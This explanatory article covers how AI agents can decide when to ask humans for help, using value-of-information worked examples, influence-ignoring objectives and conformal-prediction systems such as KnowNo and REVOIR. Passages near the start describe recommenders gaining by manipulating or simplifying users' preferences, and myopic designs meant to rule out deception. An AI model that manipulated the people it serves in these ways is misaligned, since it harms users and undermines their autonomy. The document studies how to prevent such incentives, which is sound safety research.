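# Asking humans for help when an agent's objective ignores how requests change their answers

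## Asking for help and ignoring one's influence on people

An artificial agent that acts on someone's behalf rarely knows everything that person wants. It can guess, do nothing, or ask for help before acting. A help request is any message by which an agent seeks information, permission or physical assistance from a person. Decision theorists have long valued such messages by the mistakes they prevent. Some AI safety researchers have proposed agents that ignore their own influence on people and so have no reason to manipulate anyone. These two approaches conflict because a question is useful only if it changes what a person says or does next, and an agent that ignores such changes may have no reason to ask.

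For example, suppose a person tells a household robot to bring "the bowl". The kitchen has a blue bowl and a white one, and the robot estimates a probability of 0.6 that the person wants the blue one and 0.4 that they want the white one. The payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The robot brings the bowl the person wants | 10 |
| The robot brings the other bowl | −20 |
| The robot does nothing | 0 |
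| The robot asks first | 1 less than the payoff of whatever follows |

A neutral question, such as "Which bowl do you mean?", gets a correct answer 90% of the time, whether the person wants the blue bowl or the white one. The other 10% of the time, the person names the wrong bowl through haste or a slip of the tongue.

Whether the question is worth its penalty of 1 depends on its value of information, the expected gain in later decisions from learning something before making them. The question can help only by prompting the person to say a word they would not otherwise have said, which leads the robot to make a different choice, because asking does not move the bowls or change which of them the person wants.

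### Why a designer might want an agent that ignores its influence

The standard worry concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or articles a user sees. Suppose such a system earns a point for every click. It earns more when it predicts clicks well, and it can get better at this either by learning what users like or by making their tastes simpler and so more predictable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses theSecond method as its leading example of an unsafe incentive. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) suggests one mechanism. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender may raise its click rate by first showing posts that stir strong emotions. The objective rewards this even if nobody intends it.

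One response is to make the objective penalise bad changes in users' preferences, as *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes. The method predicts, before deployment, how a recommender would shift its users' preferences, compares the prediction with a set of shifts that the designer considers safe, and penalises the difference. In simulation, the penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than the unpenalised ones. But the paper acknowledges that human preferences have no ground truth against which to check the estimates, and someone still has to decide which shifts are safe.

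Farquhar and colleagues call part of an environment "delicate" when it is both hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. They propose removing the agent's incentive to interfere with delicate things, instead of trying to create an incentive to interfere well. Their design is one case of an influence-ignoring objective, which gives an agent no credit for results it brings about by changing specified human states or responses. Applied to the recommender, their design scores each recommendation roughly by the clicks it would get from users whose tastes had developed without the recommender's influence, so changing those tastes doesn't raise the score.

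Ignoring its influence on people does not require the agent to keep their tastes constant, and it may well change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues show this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. A recommender with the ordinary objective gradually drew predictable users onto the platform and made their tastes even more predictable. Under the influence-ignoring objective, tastes still drifted, but less, at comparable accuracy. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Removing the incentive to influence people is therefore enough for safety only where the human state is also "stable", their word for a state that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to harm. The simulated users follow a rule that the experimenters assumed, so the experiment is decent evidence about how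 the incentive works but no evidence about how far real users' tastes would move.

### Why the same restriction threatens questions

A designer might reasonably fear that the bowl robot will learn to talk people into wanting whichever bowl is nearer. Suppose the designer therefore gives the robot no credit for any result that comes about through what people say in response to it. The robot then gains nothing by persuading people. But asking "Which bowl do you mean?" also works through the person's response, so the robot gains nothing by asking either, and it still incurs the penalty of 1.

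*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes an agent that decides as if its action could not affect anyone else's decisions or its own later ones. This restriction is meant to rule out deception, but the post concedes that such an agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". It argues that the agent could still be valuable as a simulator, a system that works out what some other system would do and reports the result. That may be right for a simulator, but it is of little use to anyone who wants a household robot.

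### Information, permission and physical help

Asking someone to open a door and asking which bowl they want are different kinds of requests, so an objective that ignores the agent's influence on people affects the two requests differently.

A request for information reveals something that was already true. The person already wants the blue bowl before the robot asks, and the answer "blue" reports that. A request for information about what the person wants is a clarification.

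Permission works differently. Suppose the white bowl belongs to a flatmate, and the robot asks, "May I use your bowl?" The flatmate may never have thought about it. By saying "yes", the flatmate creates permission rather than reporting permission that already existed. Using the bowl is now acceptable, though it would have been presumptuous a moment earlier.

Physical assistance changes the state of the world. If the bowl sits on a shelf beyond the robot's reach and the robot asks the person to hand it down, the help matters because it moves the bowl, and the robot may learn nothing from the exchange.

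*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes incentives for information from incentives for direct control. Its example is a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat to become fit. The right amount depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. Better tracker firmware would benefit the system only by improving its recommendation, so the incentive to improve the firmware is an incentive for information. More exercise would raise the user's fitness even if the recommendation stayed the same, so the incentive to increase exercise is an incentive for direct control.

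By that standard, a clarification helps the bowl robot only by changing what it does next. If the robot would fetch the blue bowl whatever the person said, asking was no use. But when a person lifts the bowl down, much of the job is done whether or not the robot has changed its mind. Permission helps in both ways, because the robot acts on the "yes" and the "yes" also changes the value of the act. So a repair that restores an agent's reason to seek information does not necessarily restore its reason to seek permission or physical help.

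A real message can ask for information and permission at once, as "Shall I bring the blue one?" does. An escalation, in which an agent passes a decision to a person with the authority to make it, often asks for both too.

### How to read a causal diagram

Much of the argument about these designs is about which things affect which, and the literature shows this in diagrams. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the mid-1970s. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) credit them with replacing awkward manipulations of decision trees with a single picture. In a causal influence diagram, every arrow represents a causal relationship.

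The diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, usually a rectangle, is something the agent chooses. A chance node, an oval or circle, is something the agent does not choose directly and may be uncertain about. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, an octagon or a rounded rectangle depending on the author, holds the payoff the agent maximises. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the variable at its tail affects the one at its head. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, often dotted, and means the agent knows the variable at its tail when it decides.

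The bowl example needs five nodes, connected by seven arrows. Request and Bowl are decision nodes, Wish (which bowl the person wants) and Answer are chance nodes, and Payoff is the utility node.

| Arrow | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| Wish → Answer | What the person wants affects what the person says |
| Request → Answer | The person names a bowl if the robot asks, and otherwise stays silent |
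| Answer → Bowl (information) | The robot hears the answer before it picks a bowl |
| Request → Bowl (information) | The robot knows whether it asked |
| Wish → Payoff | A bowl is right or wrong depending on the wish |
| Bowl → Payoff | The payoff depends on what the robot brings |
| Request → Payoff | Asking costs 1 |

There is no arrow from Wish to Bowl because the robot cannot directly observe what the person wants. Leaving out an arrow from Request to Wish means assuming that asking doesn't change what the person wants.

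Because arrows may never form a loop, a decision maker cannot observe a variable before making the decision that affects it, as Heckerman and Shachter (2013) point out in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*. The robot can hear the answer before it chooses a bowl, but not before it chooses whether to ask, since asking affects the answer. We can still ask how valuable it would be to know the wish before either decision, because neither decision affects the wish.

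The diagrams also offer a quick test for unwanted incentives. Everitt and colleagues prove in *Agent Incentives* that, in a diagram with one decision, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a utility node. Whether the agent does have that incentive depends on the probabilities and payoffs. In the recommender, the chain runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks. The bowl example has two decisions, but fixing a rule for the later one, such as "bring whichever bowl the person names, and do nothing if the person is silent", turns Bowl into an ordinary node. A chain then runs from Request through Answer and Bowl to Payoff. No chain passes through Wish, because no arrow leads into it. The answer therefore meets the same condition as the user's opinions. The test identifies the channels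 through which an agent can gain, and both an honest question and a manipulative post need such a channel.

### Three things a designer can hold fixed

A designer who instructs an agent to ignore its influence on a person must also specify which facts about the person the agent should treat as beyond its influence. Decision analysts call a variable unresponsive to a decision if it takes the same value whichever way the decision goes. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of a physician who decides whether to recommend a treatment. Some patients take the treatment only if the physician recommends it, some only if the physician does not, some always and some never. Patients of the first type are called compliant. Whether a compliant patient takes the treatment depends on the recommendation, but being compliant is unresponsive to it, because it describes what the patient would do in either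 case.

The people the robot serves can differ in the same way. The last three columns of the illustrative table below show what each person would say after each action the robot might take.

| Person | Wants | Robot stays silent | "Which bowl do you mean?" | "The white one, then?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speaker | blue | silence | "blue" | "blue" |
| Agreeable speaker | blue | silence | "blue" | "white" |
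| Distracted speaker | blue | silence | "white" | "white" |

The answer is the single entry for what the person actually says after a particular request, including silence. The response function is the person's whole list of entries, covering what he or she would say to each possible request. Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, call the general form of such a list a "mapping variable". The underlying preference is the entry under "Wants". All three people here have the same underlying preference, but each has a different response function. A robot that asked the neutral question would still hear the same answer from the clear speaker and the agreeable one.

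If the designer holds the person's answer fixed, the robot scores its options as though the person would say the same thing whatever it did. If the designer holds the response function fixed, the robot can account for different requests getting different replies, but it gets no credit for turning someone who states their preference clearly into someone who tends to agree. Holding the underlying preference fixed denies the robot credit only for changing which bowl the person wants.

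Everitt and colleagues come close to this last option in their redesign of the recommender. They separate the user's original opinions from those influenced by the posts, and they reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the user would make with their original opinions. The system then has no incentive to alter opinions, but it still has an incentive to deliver posts that people like. The recommender has an advantage over the robot because its model of the user comes from data collected beforehand, whereas the robot has only its 0.6 and 0.4 and must get anything better from the person in front of it.

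"Ignore your effect on the user" could describe any of the three designs. They treat the question about the bowls differently, so whether the robot has any reason to give up 1 to ask it depends on which design the designer built.

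## Calculating what a question is worth

An agent that models the effect of asking can estimate what a question is worth before asking it. To do this, it needs a belief about what the person wants, a value for each outcome and a prediction of how the person will answer.

1. Give each thing the person might want a probability.
2. Find the best action under that belief and note its expected payoff.
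3. List the answers the person might give and work out how probable each one is.
4. Work out what the agent would believe after each answer.
5. Find the best action under each of those new beliefs.
6. Average the payoffs of those actions, weighted by the probabilities of the answers. Subtract the payoff from step 2, which leaves the value of information, and then subtract the cost of asking.

If the result is positive, the agent should ask.

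The procedure comes from business statistics. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to help managers decide whether an experiment was worth running. They called the procedure "preposterior analysis" because the analyst works out the best act for each possible result before seeing any of them. Ronald Howard's article *Information Value Theory* (1966) is the other standard reference.

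### The bowls, worked through

If the robot doesn't ask, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 for bringing the blue bowl and 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 for bringing the white one. Doing nothing has a payoff of 0, so that is the robot's best choice without asking.

Now suppose the robot asks "Which bowl do you mean?" The person says "blue" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The probability that the person wants the blue bowl and says "blue" is 0.54, so on hearing "blue" the robot should raise its probability for the blue bowl from 0.6 to 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93.

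| The person says | Probability | New belief in blue | Best action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.58 | 0.93 | bring the blue bowl | 7.93 |
| "white" | 0.42 | 0.14 | bring the white bowl | 5.71 |

The average is 0.58 × 7.93 + 0.42 × 5.71 = 7. In symbols, let V(b) be the expected payoff of the best action under belief b, and let b_y be the belief after answer y. The value of information of a question q is then

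VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b),

with the sum running over the possible answers. For the bowls it is 7 − 0 = 7, and taking off the cost of 1 leaves 6.

All of the gain comes from the robot's ability to change its choice after hearing the answer. Averaged over the two answers, its belief in blue is still 0.6, because the robot can't expect the answer to shift its belief in one particular direction.

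The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* states that the value of information, before any deduction for obtaining it, is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The value is zero if the best action is the same whatever the agent observes. The value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of information from an imperfect source. A perfectly reliable answer about the bowls would be worth 10, so no question about which bowl the person wants can be worth more than that.

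The same section has an example in which taking control of a source of information makes an agent worse off. The agent must decide whether to call about a possible fire, and it can check for smoke first. Its best policy has an expected payoff of −22.6. If the agent can instead make or prevent the smoke, without seeing whether there is a fire, the expected payoff falls to −23.2, because smoke the agent controls is no longer evidence of a fire. Similarly, a robot that dictated the person's answer could not learn anything from it.

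### How reliable the answer has to be

Let r be the probability that the person names the right bowl, whichever one it is. Acting on "blue" adds 0.6 × r × 10 for when the person meant it and subtracts 0.4 × (1 − r) × 20 for when they misspoke, which comes to 14r − 8. The same calculation for "white" gives 16r − 12. If either result is negative, the robot does better to do nothing after that answer, so the answer contributes 0.

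| Reliability r | Answers the robot acts on | Value of the question before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.75 | both | 30r − 20 |
| 0.57 to 0.75 | only "blue" | 14r − 8 |
| 0.5 to 0.57 | neither | 0 |

Asking pays when this value exceeds 1. The crossing point falls in the middle row, where 14r − 8 = 1 gives r = 9/14, or about 0.64. So the robot should still ask someone who is right only two times in three, but it should act only if it hears "blue". Blue was ahead to begin with, so a shaky "blue" is enough to tip the decision and a shaky "white" isn't. A robot that had to bring whichever bowl the person named would need a reliability of 0.7 before asking paid. (Someone who nearly always named the wrong bowl would also be worth asking, provided the robot knew this and did the opposite.)

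### Reducing uncertainty and improving the decision

Many systems choose their questions by expected information gain, the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The robot starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the bowl, and the neutral question removes 0.51 bits on average.

Suppose the robot also has no idea whether the person is about to eat soup or cereal. Either bowl can hold either food, and the food doesn't affect which bowl the person wants. Asking "Soup or cereal?" would get a reliable answer and remove one bit of uncertainty, about twice as much as the question about the bowls. But the robot would do the same thing after either answer, so the question is worth nothing and carries a penalty of 1. A robot that maximised information gain would still ask it first.

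Even a question about the right subject can inform the robot without changing what it does. The robot should bring the blue bowl only if its belief in blue is above 2/3, because that is where 10p − 20(1 − p) turns positive. If the person's answers are right 55% of the time, hearing "blue" raises the belief from 0.60 to about 0.65, which is still too low for the robot to act. Two such answers in agreement would raise it to 0.69, assuming independent errors, which is high enough. So an agent that looks only one question ahead can value a question at zero even when it would be a useful first step.

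Rules that tell an agent to ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level have a related fault, in that they ignore the stakes. If we divide every bowl payoff by 20, so that the right bowl is worth 0.5 and the wrong one −1, but keep the penalty for asking at 1, the robot is exactly as unsure as before. The question is now worth only 0.35, which is less than the penalty, so the robot shouldn't ask it. Raiffa and Schlaifer similarly complained that their fellow statisticians treated .05 and .95 with the superstitious awe usually reserved for 13. A fixed level doesn't require anyone to put numbers on the payoffs, though, which is part of the appeal of triggers built on conformal prediction.

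### Two attempts with language models

Nobody hands a language model a tidy table of wishes and answers. Two methods from 2026 have the model produce the table itself.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe a method that needs no training. They prompt a model to assign a probability to each thing the user might want. The model then considers several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, predicts how a user with each possible wish would answer, and estimates how each answer would change its probabilities. It asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a positive net value.

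They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on four tasks. In the first, the model had to guess which of 100 animals the other player had in mind, for a reward of 1. In the second, it had to pick the right diagnosis from 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. In the third, it had to choose a flight for someone after seeing five of their earlier choices. In the fourth, it had to shop from requests with the details removed.

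On the two guessing games together, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. (The published accuracies reproduce these scores if one counts ten animal games for every diagnosis.) Always using the full allowance of questions, 20 for an animal and 10 for a diagnosis, scored higher than both, at 14.40. There is little to gain from working out when to stop when the cost is this low. At a cost of 0.05, the method scored 9.07, compared with 6.00 for using the full allowance and 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions. On flights, the method earned the same reward as always asking four questions, 0.36, but asked about one and a half on average.

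In the guessing games with Gemini-2.5-Flash, the advantage depended on cost. The alternatives benefited from tuning, because the researchers tried nine settings and kept the best one at each cost.

| Cost per question | Dong and colleagues' method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

Dong and colleagues stress that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by as much as 1.36 points. The 1.36 figure is uncertain, because their appendix gives scores of 4.05 and 3.79 for the same model, games and cost, a gap of only 0.26. In the bottom row of the table, the method did worse than never asking anything. An agent with accurate estimates should never expect that, since it can always decline to ask, so the model presumably overestimated what its questions would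 achieve. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases.

The stakes did have the intended effect in one of their worked cases. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 in both games. In the animal game, the method stopped after about eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, while an agent that waited for 90% confidence continued to the seventeenth question and made the same guess. In the medical game, the confidence-based agent reached 90% after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The method continued to the thirteenth question and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

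*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents the second method, REVOIR, which allows open-ended questions. In its question-answering version, a language model writes five guesses at what the user means and scores each for how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts five questions, simulates the reply that a user with each meaning would give, and estimates how good its final response would be after each reply. REVOIR sends the best question only if it scores higher than responding immediately, after subtracting a penalty for the user's reading and writing. Messages within a word budget carry no penalty, and beyond that budget the penalty grows steadily.

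The two groups use "value of information" for different quantities. Dong and colleagues use it in the usual sense, for the gain from asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use it for the expected value of acting after the answer, before subtracting the value of acting now. In the bowls example, both quantities are 7 because acting now is worth 0. If the robot could also bring both bowls at once for a payoff of 4, the gain from asking would be 3, but REVOIR's "value of information" would still be 7. Both methods would still lead the robot to ask, since 3 is more than the cost of 1, and 7 − 1 is more than 4. But anyone who compared REVOIR's figure directly with the cost of a question would ask far too often.

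### What REVOIR gained

ADAPT is a simulated household in which an agent prepares meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR, running on Llama-3.1-70B, satisfied 51.5% for the kinds of user in the benchmark's training set and 49.5% for new kinds. With examples of the first group in its prompt, the figures rose to 58.8% and 56.0%. A model that other researchers had trained to ask good questions in this household satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR was also at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the others could ask as they went.

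The results on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, are less dramatic but more informative about why the method works. A typical question is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which is ambiguous because there are several versions of the film. A language model scores the final answers from 0 to 1. For comparison, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that pursues information gain but is otherwise the same. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

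| Method | Average questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| Information-gain twin, smallest budget | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| Information-gain twin, largest budget | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Ask until uncertainty falls below a set level | 3.86 | 0.522 |
| Plain reasoning agent | 3.80 | 0.541 |
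| Majority vote of 20 reasoning agents | 5.63 | 0.564 |
| Model that already knows the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

With a large budget, the twin asked nine questions and did no better than REVOIR did with two. As with the soup question, it kept asking because it was still learning things, whether or not they improved the answer. This is the best evidence here that seeking information and seeking a better answer lead to different behavior in practice. REVOIR's advantage over the plain reasoning agent is much smaller. It scored almost the same but asked about half as many questions. The vote of 20 scored highest, but it used more than three times as much text as any REVOIR setting.

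The size of the gain also depended on the underlying model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering at once than by any method that asked questions. Its answers were long and covered several readings. For the Santa question, for example, it listed the actors from four different productions. The marking didn't penalise length. Like the robot that brings both bowls, a model that can cover several readings with little penalty has much less reason to ask.

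### When the person can correct a mistake

An agent can often learn what a person wants by acting, because the exchange continues afterward, but most work on clarification assumes that it ends when the agent acts. Suppose the person can send the robot back, so that a wrong first delivery subtracts 2 for the extra trip instead of 20. If the robot brings the blue bowl straight away, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. If it asks first, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 − 1 = 8.8. The question was worth 6 before, but it is now worth only 0.6, which is less than the 1 subtracted for asking.

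REVOIR includes possible corrections in the value of acting. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct wrong answers, REVOIR with the largest budget asked 2.58 questions instead of 5.57 and received 1.27 corrections, and its score rose slightly. With the smallest budget, it also asked fewer questions, but total interruptions, including corrections, rose from 1.94 to 2.24. The agent that asked until its uncertainty was low enough asked more questions instead of fewer, going from about four to ten.

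Leaving errors for the person to fix makes sense only if the person notices and can undo them. The simulated user checked every answer against the intended meaning, but a person who asks a factual question may not notice that the reply is about the wrong film.

Plain reasoning agents did not find this balance by thinking longer. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini more reasoning effort, it asked fewer questions, and above the "low" setting it asked very few. Its answers became only slightly more accurate, and the improvement was uneven. They found similar trends in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They suggest that the models use the additional reasoning to compose a better answer, and very little of it to consider whether they have understood the request. All three are their makers' smaller models, so larger ones may behave differently.

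### Predicting how people answer

Both groups tested their methods on simulated users. Nobody in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' study talked with REVOIR, but nine people read logged conversations and said whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. However, they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, so real users might correct an agent less often than the simulated user does.

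Each method also relies on its own model of how people answer. REVOIR can tolerate some error in that model. It still had the highest score in the setting without corrections when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess", which its model did not account for. This kind of error is fairly harmless, though, because the agent can detect that it has learned nothing from the reply.

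Answers that consistently mislead in one direction do more damage, and Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give a reason to expect them. What people tell a robot depends on what they believe about it. In their example, someone asks for tea, and the robot makes it with the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. Asking "Are you sure that's all you need?" would not have helped, because the person never imagined that anyone would make tea that way.

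The same thing could happen with the bowls. Suppose people who want the white bowl often believe the robot can't reach it, so three-quarters of them say "blue". People who want the blue bowl still say so 90% of the time. A robot that assumes 90% reliability for everyone will value the question at 6, ask it, and bring whichever bowl the person names. Its actual expected payoff is 0.6 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) + 0.4 × (0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 20) − 1 = −1.8, which is worse than if it had stayed where it was.

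## Asking when several options remain plausible: conformal prediction in robots

Few designers know the payoffs or have the model of people's answers that this calculation needs. A simpler rule is to ask whenever more than one action still looks plausible. Deciding what counts as plausible is hard because language models often give high scores to wrong actions. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set a cutoff on the model's scores, so that the set of options it keeps contains the right one at a chosen rate.

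*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system that applies conformal prediction to robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four different next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which of the five is correct. The probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
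3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off, which the designers calculated beforehand from cases with known right answers.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

In one example from Ren and colleagues, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The model gives 0.44 to the plastic bowl, 0.41 to the metal bowl and less than 0.1 to each of two steps that involve a bin. The cut-off is 0.21, so only the two bowls stay in the set, and the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?"

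The multiple-choice format matters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which makes it a poor guide to whether the plan is right. Ren and colleagues tested whole-sentence scoring with requests that included vague numbers, such as "a few blocks". The robot asked for help every time, and its sets contained about four options on average. When it scored only the letters labelling the options, it asked 79% of the time, and the sets averaged about two options.

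### Setting the cut-off

The designers collect N calibration cases and label the right option in each. For every case they compute 1 minus the score that the model gave to the right option, which is large when the model did badly. They then choose an error rate ε that they can tolerate and calculate

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The k-th smallest of the N numbers is called q̂, and the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.

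Suppose the designers of the bowl robot have 19 calibration cases and accept an error rate of 10%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. Here are 19 made-up numbers in order:

0.04, 0.06, 0.09, 0.11, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.24, 0.27, 0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, **0.70**, 0.88.

The 18th smallest is 0.70, so the cut-off is 0.30. If the model scores the blue bowl at 0.6 and the white one at 0.4, both are in the set, so the robot asks for help.

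The calculation uses 20 rather than 19 because the new request is added to the 19 old cases. If the new request is the same kind as the old ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The set misses the right option only if the new number is larger than the 18th smallest of the old ones, which puts it in 19th or 20th place. Assuming no ties, the chance of that is 2 in 20.

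Whether the robot asks depends on the chosen error rate, ε. At 20%, k is 16, q̂ is 0.58 and the cut-off rises to 0.42. The white bowl drops out of the prediction set, so the robot brings the blue one without asking. Under the original payoffs, bringing the blue bowl has an expected payoff of −2, compared with 6 for asking.

### What the guarantee covers

The basic guarantee, called coverage, is that the set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − ε. This probability is an average over both the draw of the calibration cases and the new request, so a designer who calibrates once and then deploys the robot may get lower coverage from an unlucky batch. With 19 calibration cases and ε = 0.1, the true coverage has about a one in twelve chance of being below 80%.

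Ren and colleagues use 400 calibration cases and a stricter internal target. To guarantee 85% success, they calibrate for an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%. The guarantee then holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

The coverage guarantee is still an average over requests. Suppose nine requests in ten are routine and the tenth involves the stove. A robot would satisfy a 90% guarantee if its set always contained the right option for routine requests and never contained it for the stove.

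Getting from coverage to a completed task takes further assumptions.

- **Exchangeability.** The calibration cases and the new cases could be swapped without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this, and that is what Ren and colleagues assume.
- **A correct option in the list.** If none of the four steps the model wrote is right, the fifth option counts as the right one, and the person has to supply the missing action.
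- **A correct human reply.** The person picks the right option if it is in the set and stops the robot if it isn't.
- **A sound body.** The text describes the scene accurately, and the robot can carry out whatever step it settles on.

The main attraction of conformal prediction is that it doesn't need good scores from the model. With poor scores, the robot asks more questions instead of making more errors. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, the new model favoured the letters D and E over A and B regardless of content. The right option was still in the set often enough to meet the target, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L.

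The exchangeability assumption fails more easily. Suppose a new flatmate moves in, and the model scores the right option below 0.30 in a quarter of this person's cases. Coverage for the flatmate is then 75%, and the robot cannot detect this from its scores. This is ordinary distribution shift, meaning that the new cases come from a different source than the calibration cases. (A robot's own questions can also cause a shift by changing how people talk to it.) The remedy is to calibrate again, which is tedious but feasible. Labelling 400 cases took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single steps and about four hours for longer plans.

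In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) tested KnowNo under distribution shift, using 100 requests with unfamiliar objects and instructions. The target coverage, meaning how often the set should contain the right option, was 85%. Actual coverage was 85% with GPT-4 Turbo and 80% with GPT-3.5. A five-point gap in 100 cases could be luck, so this is only weak evidence that shift lowers coverage. On a batch of only clear requests, which is also a shift, GPT-4 Turbo's coverage rose to 95%.

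### Plans with several steps

A robot clearing a table makes several choices, and each one changes what it sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Calibrating each step separately also wouldn't give a useful guarantee for the whole task, since five independent steps with 90% coverage each would all be covered only 59% of the time.

Ren and colleagues treat each whole plan as a single case, scored by the lowest score the right option received at any step. They calculate the cut-off from these lowest scores, and the robot applies it at every step. If the right option's lowest score meets the cut-off, its scores at all other steps do too, so the right option is in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − ε.

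The calibration plans follow only correct actions, so a robot that makes a mistake ends up in a situation they don't cover. By then the trial already counts as one of the permitted failures, so the guarantee still holds. However, the lowest of several scores tends to be lower than any one of them, so the cut-off is lower and the robot asks more often at every step.

Whole plans must still come from the same distribution as the calibration plans. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes exchangeability as less plausible in sequential settings, but credits KnowNo with tying an uncertainty estimate to an explicit rule for asking for help.

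Sometimes several options are acceptable, as when someone asks for a soda and would take a Coke or a Sprite. Ren and colleagues calibrate on whichever acceptable option has the highest score, so the guarantee is that the set contains that option.

### How the robots performed

The first experiments used a simulated arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about names ("receptacle" for a bowl), numbers ("a few blocks") or positions ("next to the green bowl"). Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials for each kind, with a target of 85%, and compared KnowNo with five alternatives:

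- Simple Set, which adds options from the top until their scores sum to the target;
- Ensemble Set, which does the same with votes from 20 versions of the prompt;
- Prompt Set, in which the model lists the plausible options itself;
- Binary, in which the model says whether it is certain;
- No Help, which never asks.

KnowNo came closest to the target overall. Its advantage over Simple Set grew as instructions became more ambiguous, and at some success levels it needed up to 24% less help. Ensemble Set did well at the less demanding targets but required 20 times the computation. In some scenarios, none of its 20 votes went to the right option, so lowering the threshold could not include it.

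The next experiments used real robots. In the first task, an arm sorted toy food by a person's likes and dislikes after being told only some of them. KnowNo and Simple Set were each tested in 50 trials. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them away or threw them out.

| Task and method | Chose a correct plan | Completed the task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
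| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, every trial |
| Sorting, No Help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, No Help | 62% | 51% | never |

The researchers tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success, so the last column gives the fair comparison. KnowNo asked for help less in both tasks, but it still asked in 92% of the sorting trials, which left the robot little independence.

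The kitchen robot also fell nine percentage points short of its target for task completion. Its planning was good enough, but its physical actions succeeded only about 86% of the time, and the guarantee assumes they always succeed. The experiments did not test the other major assumption, that the human replies correctly.

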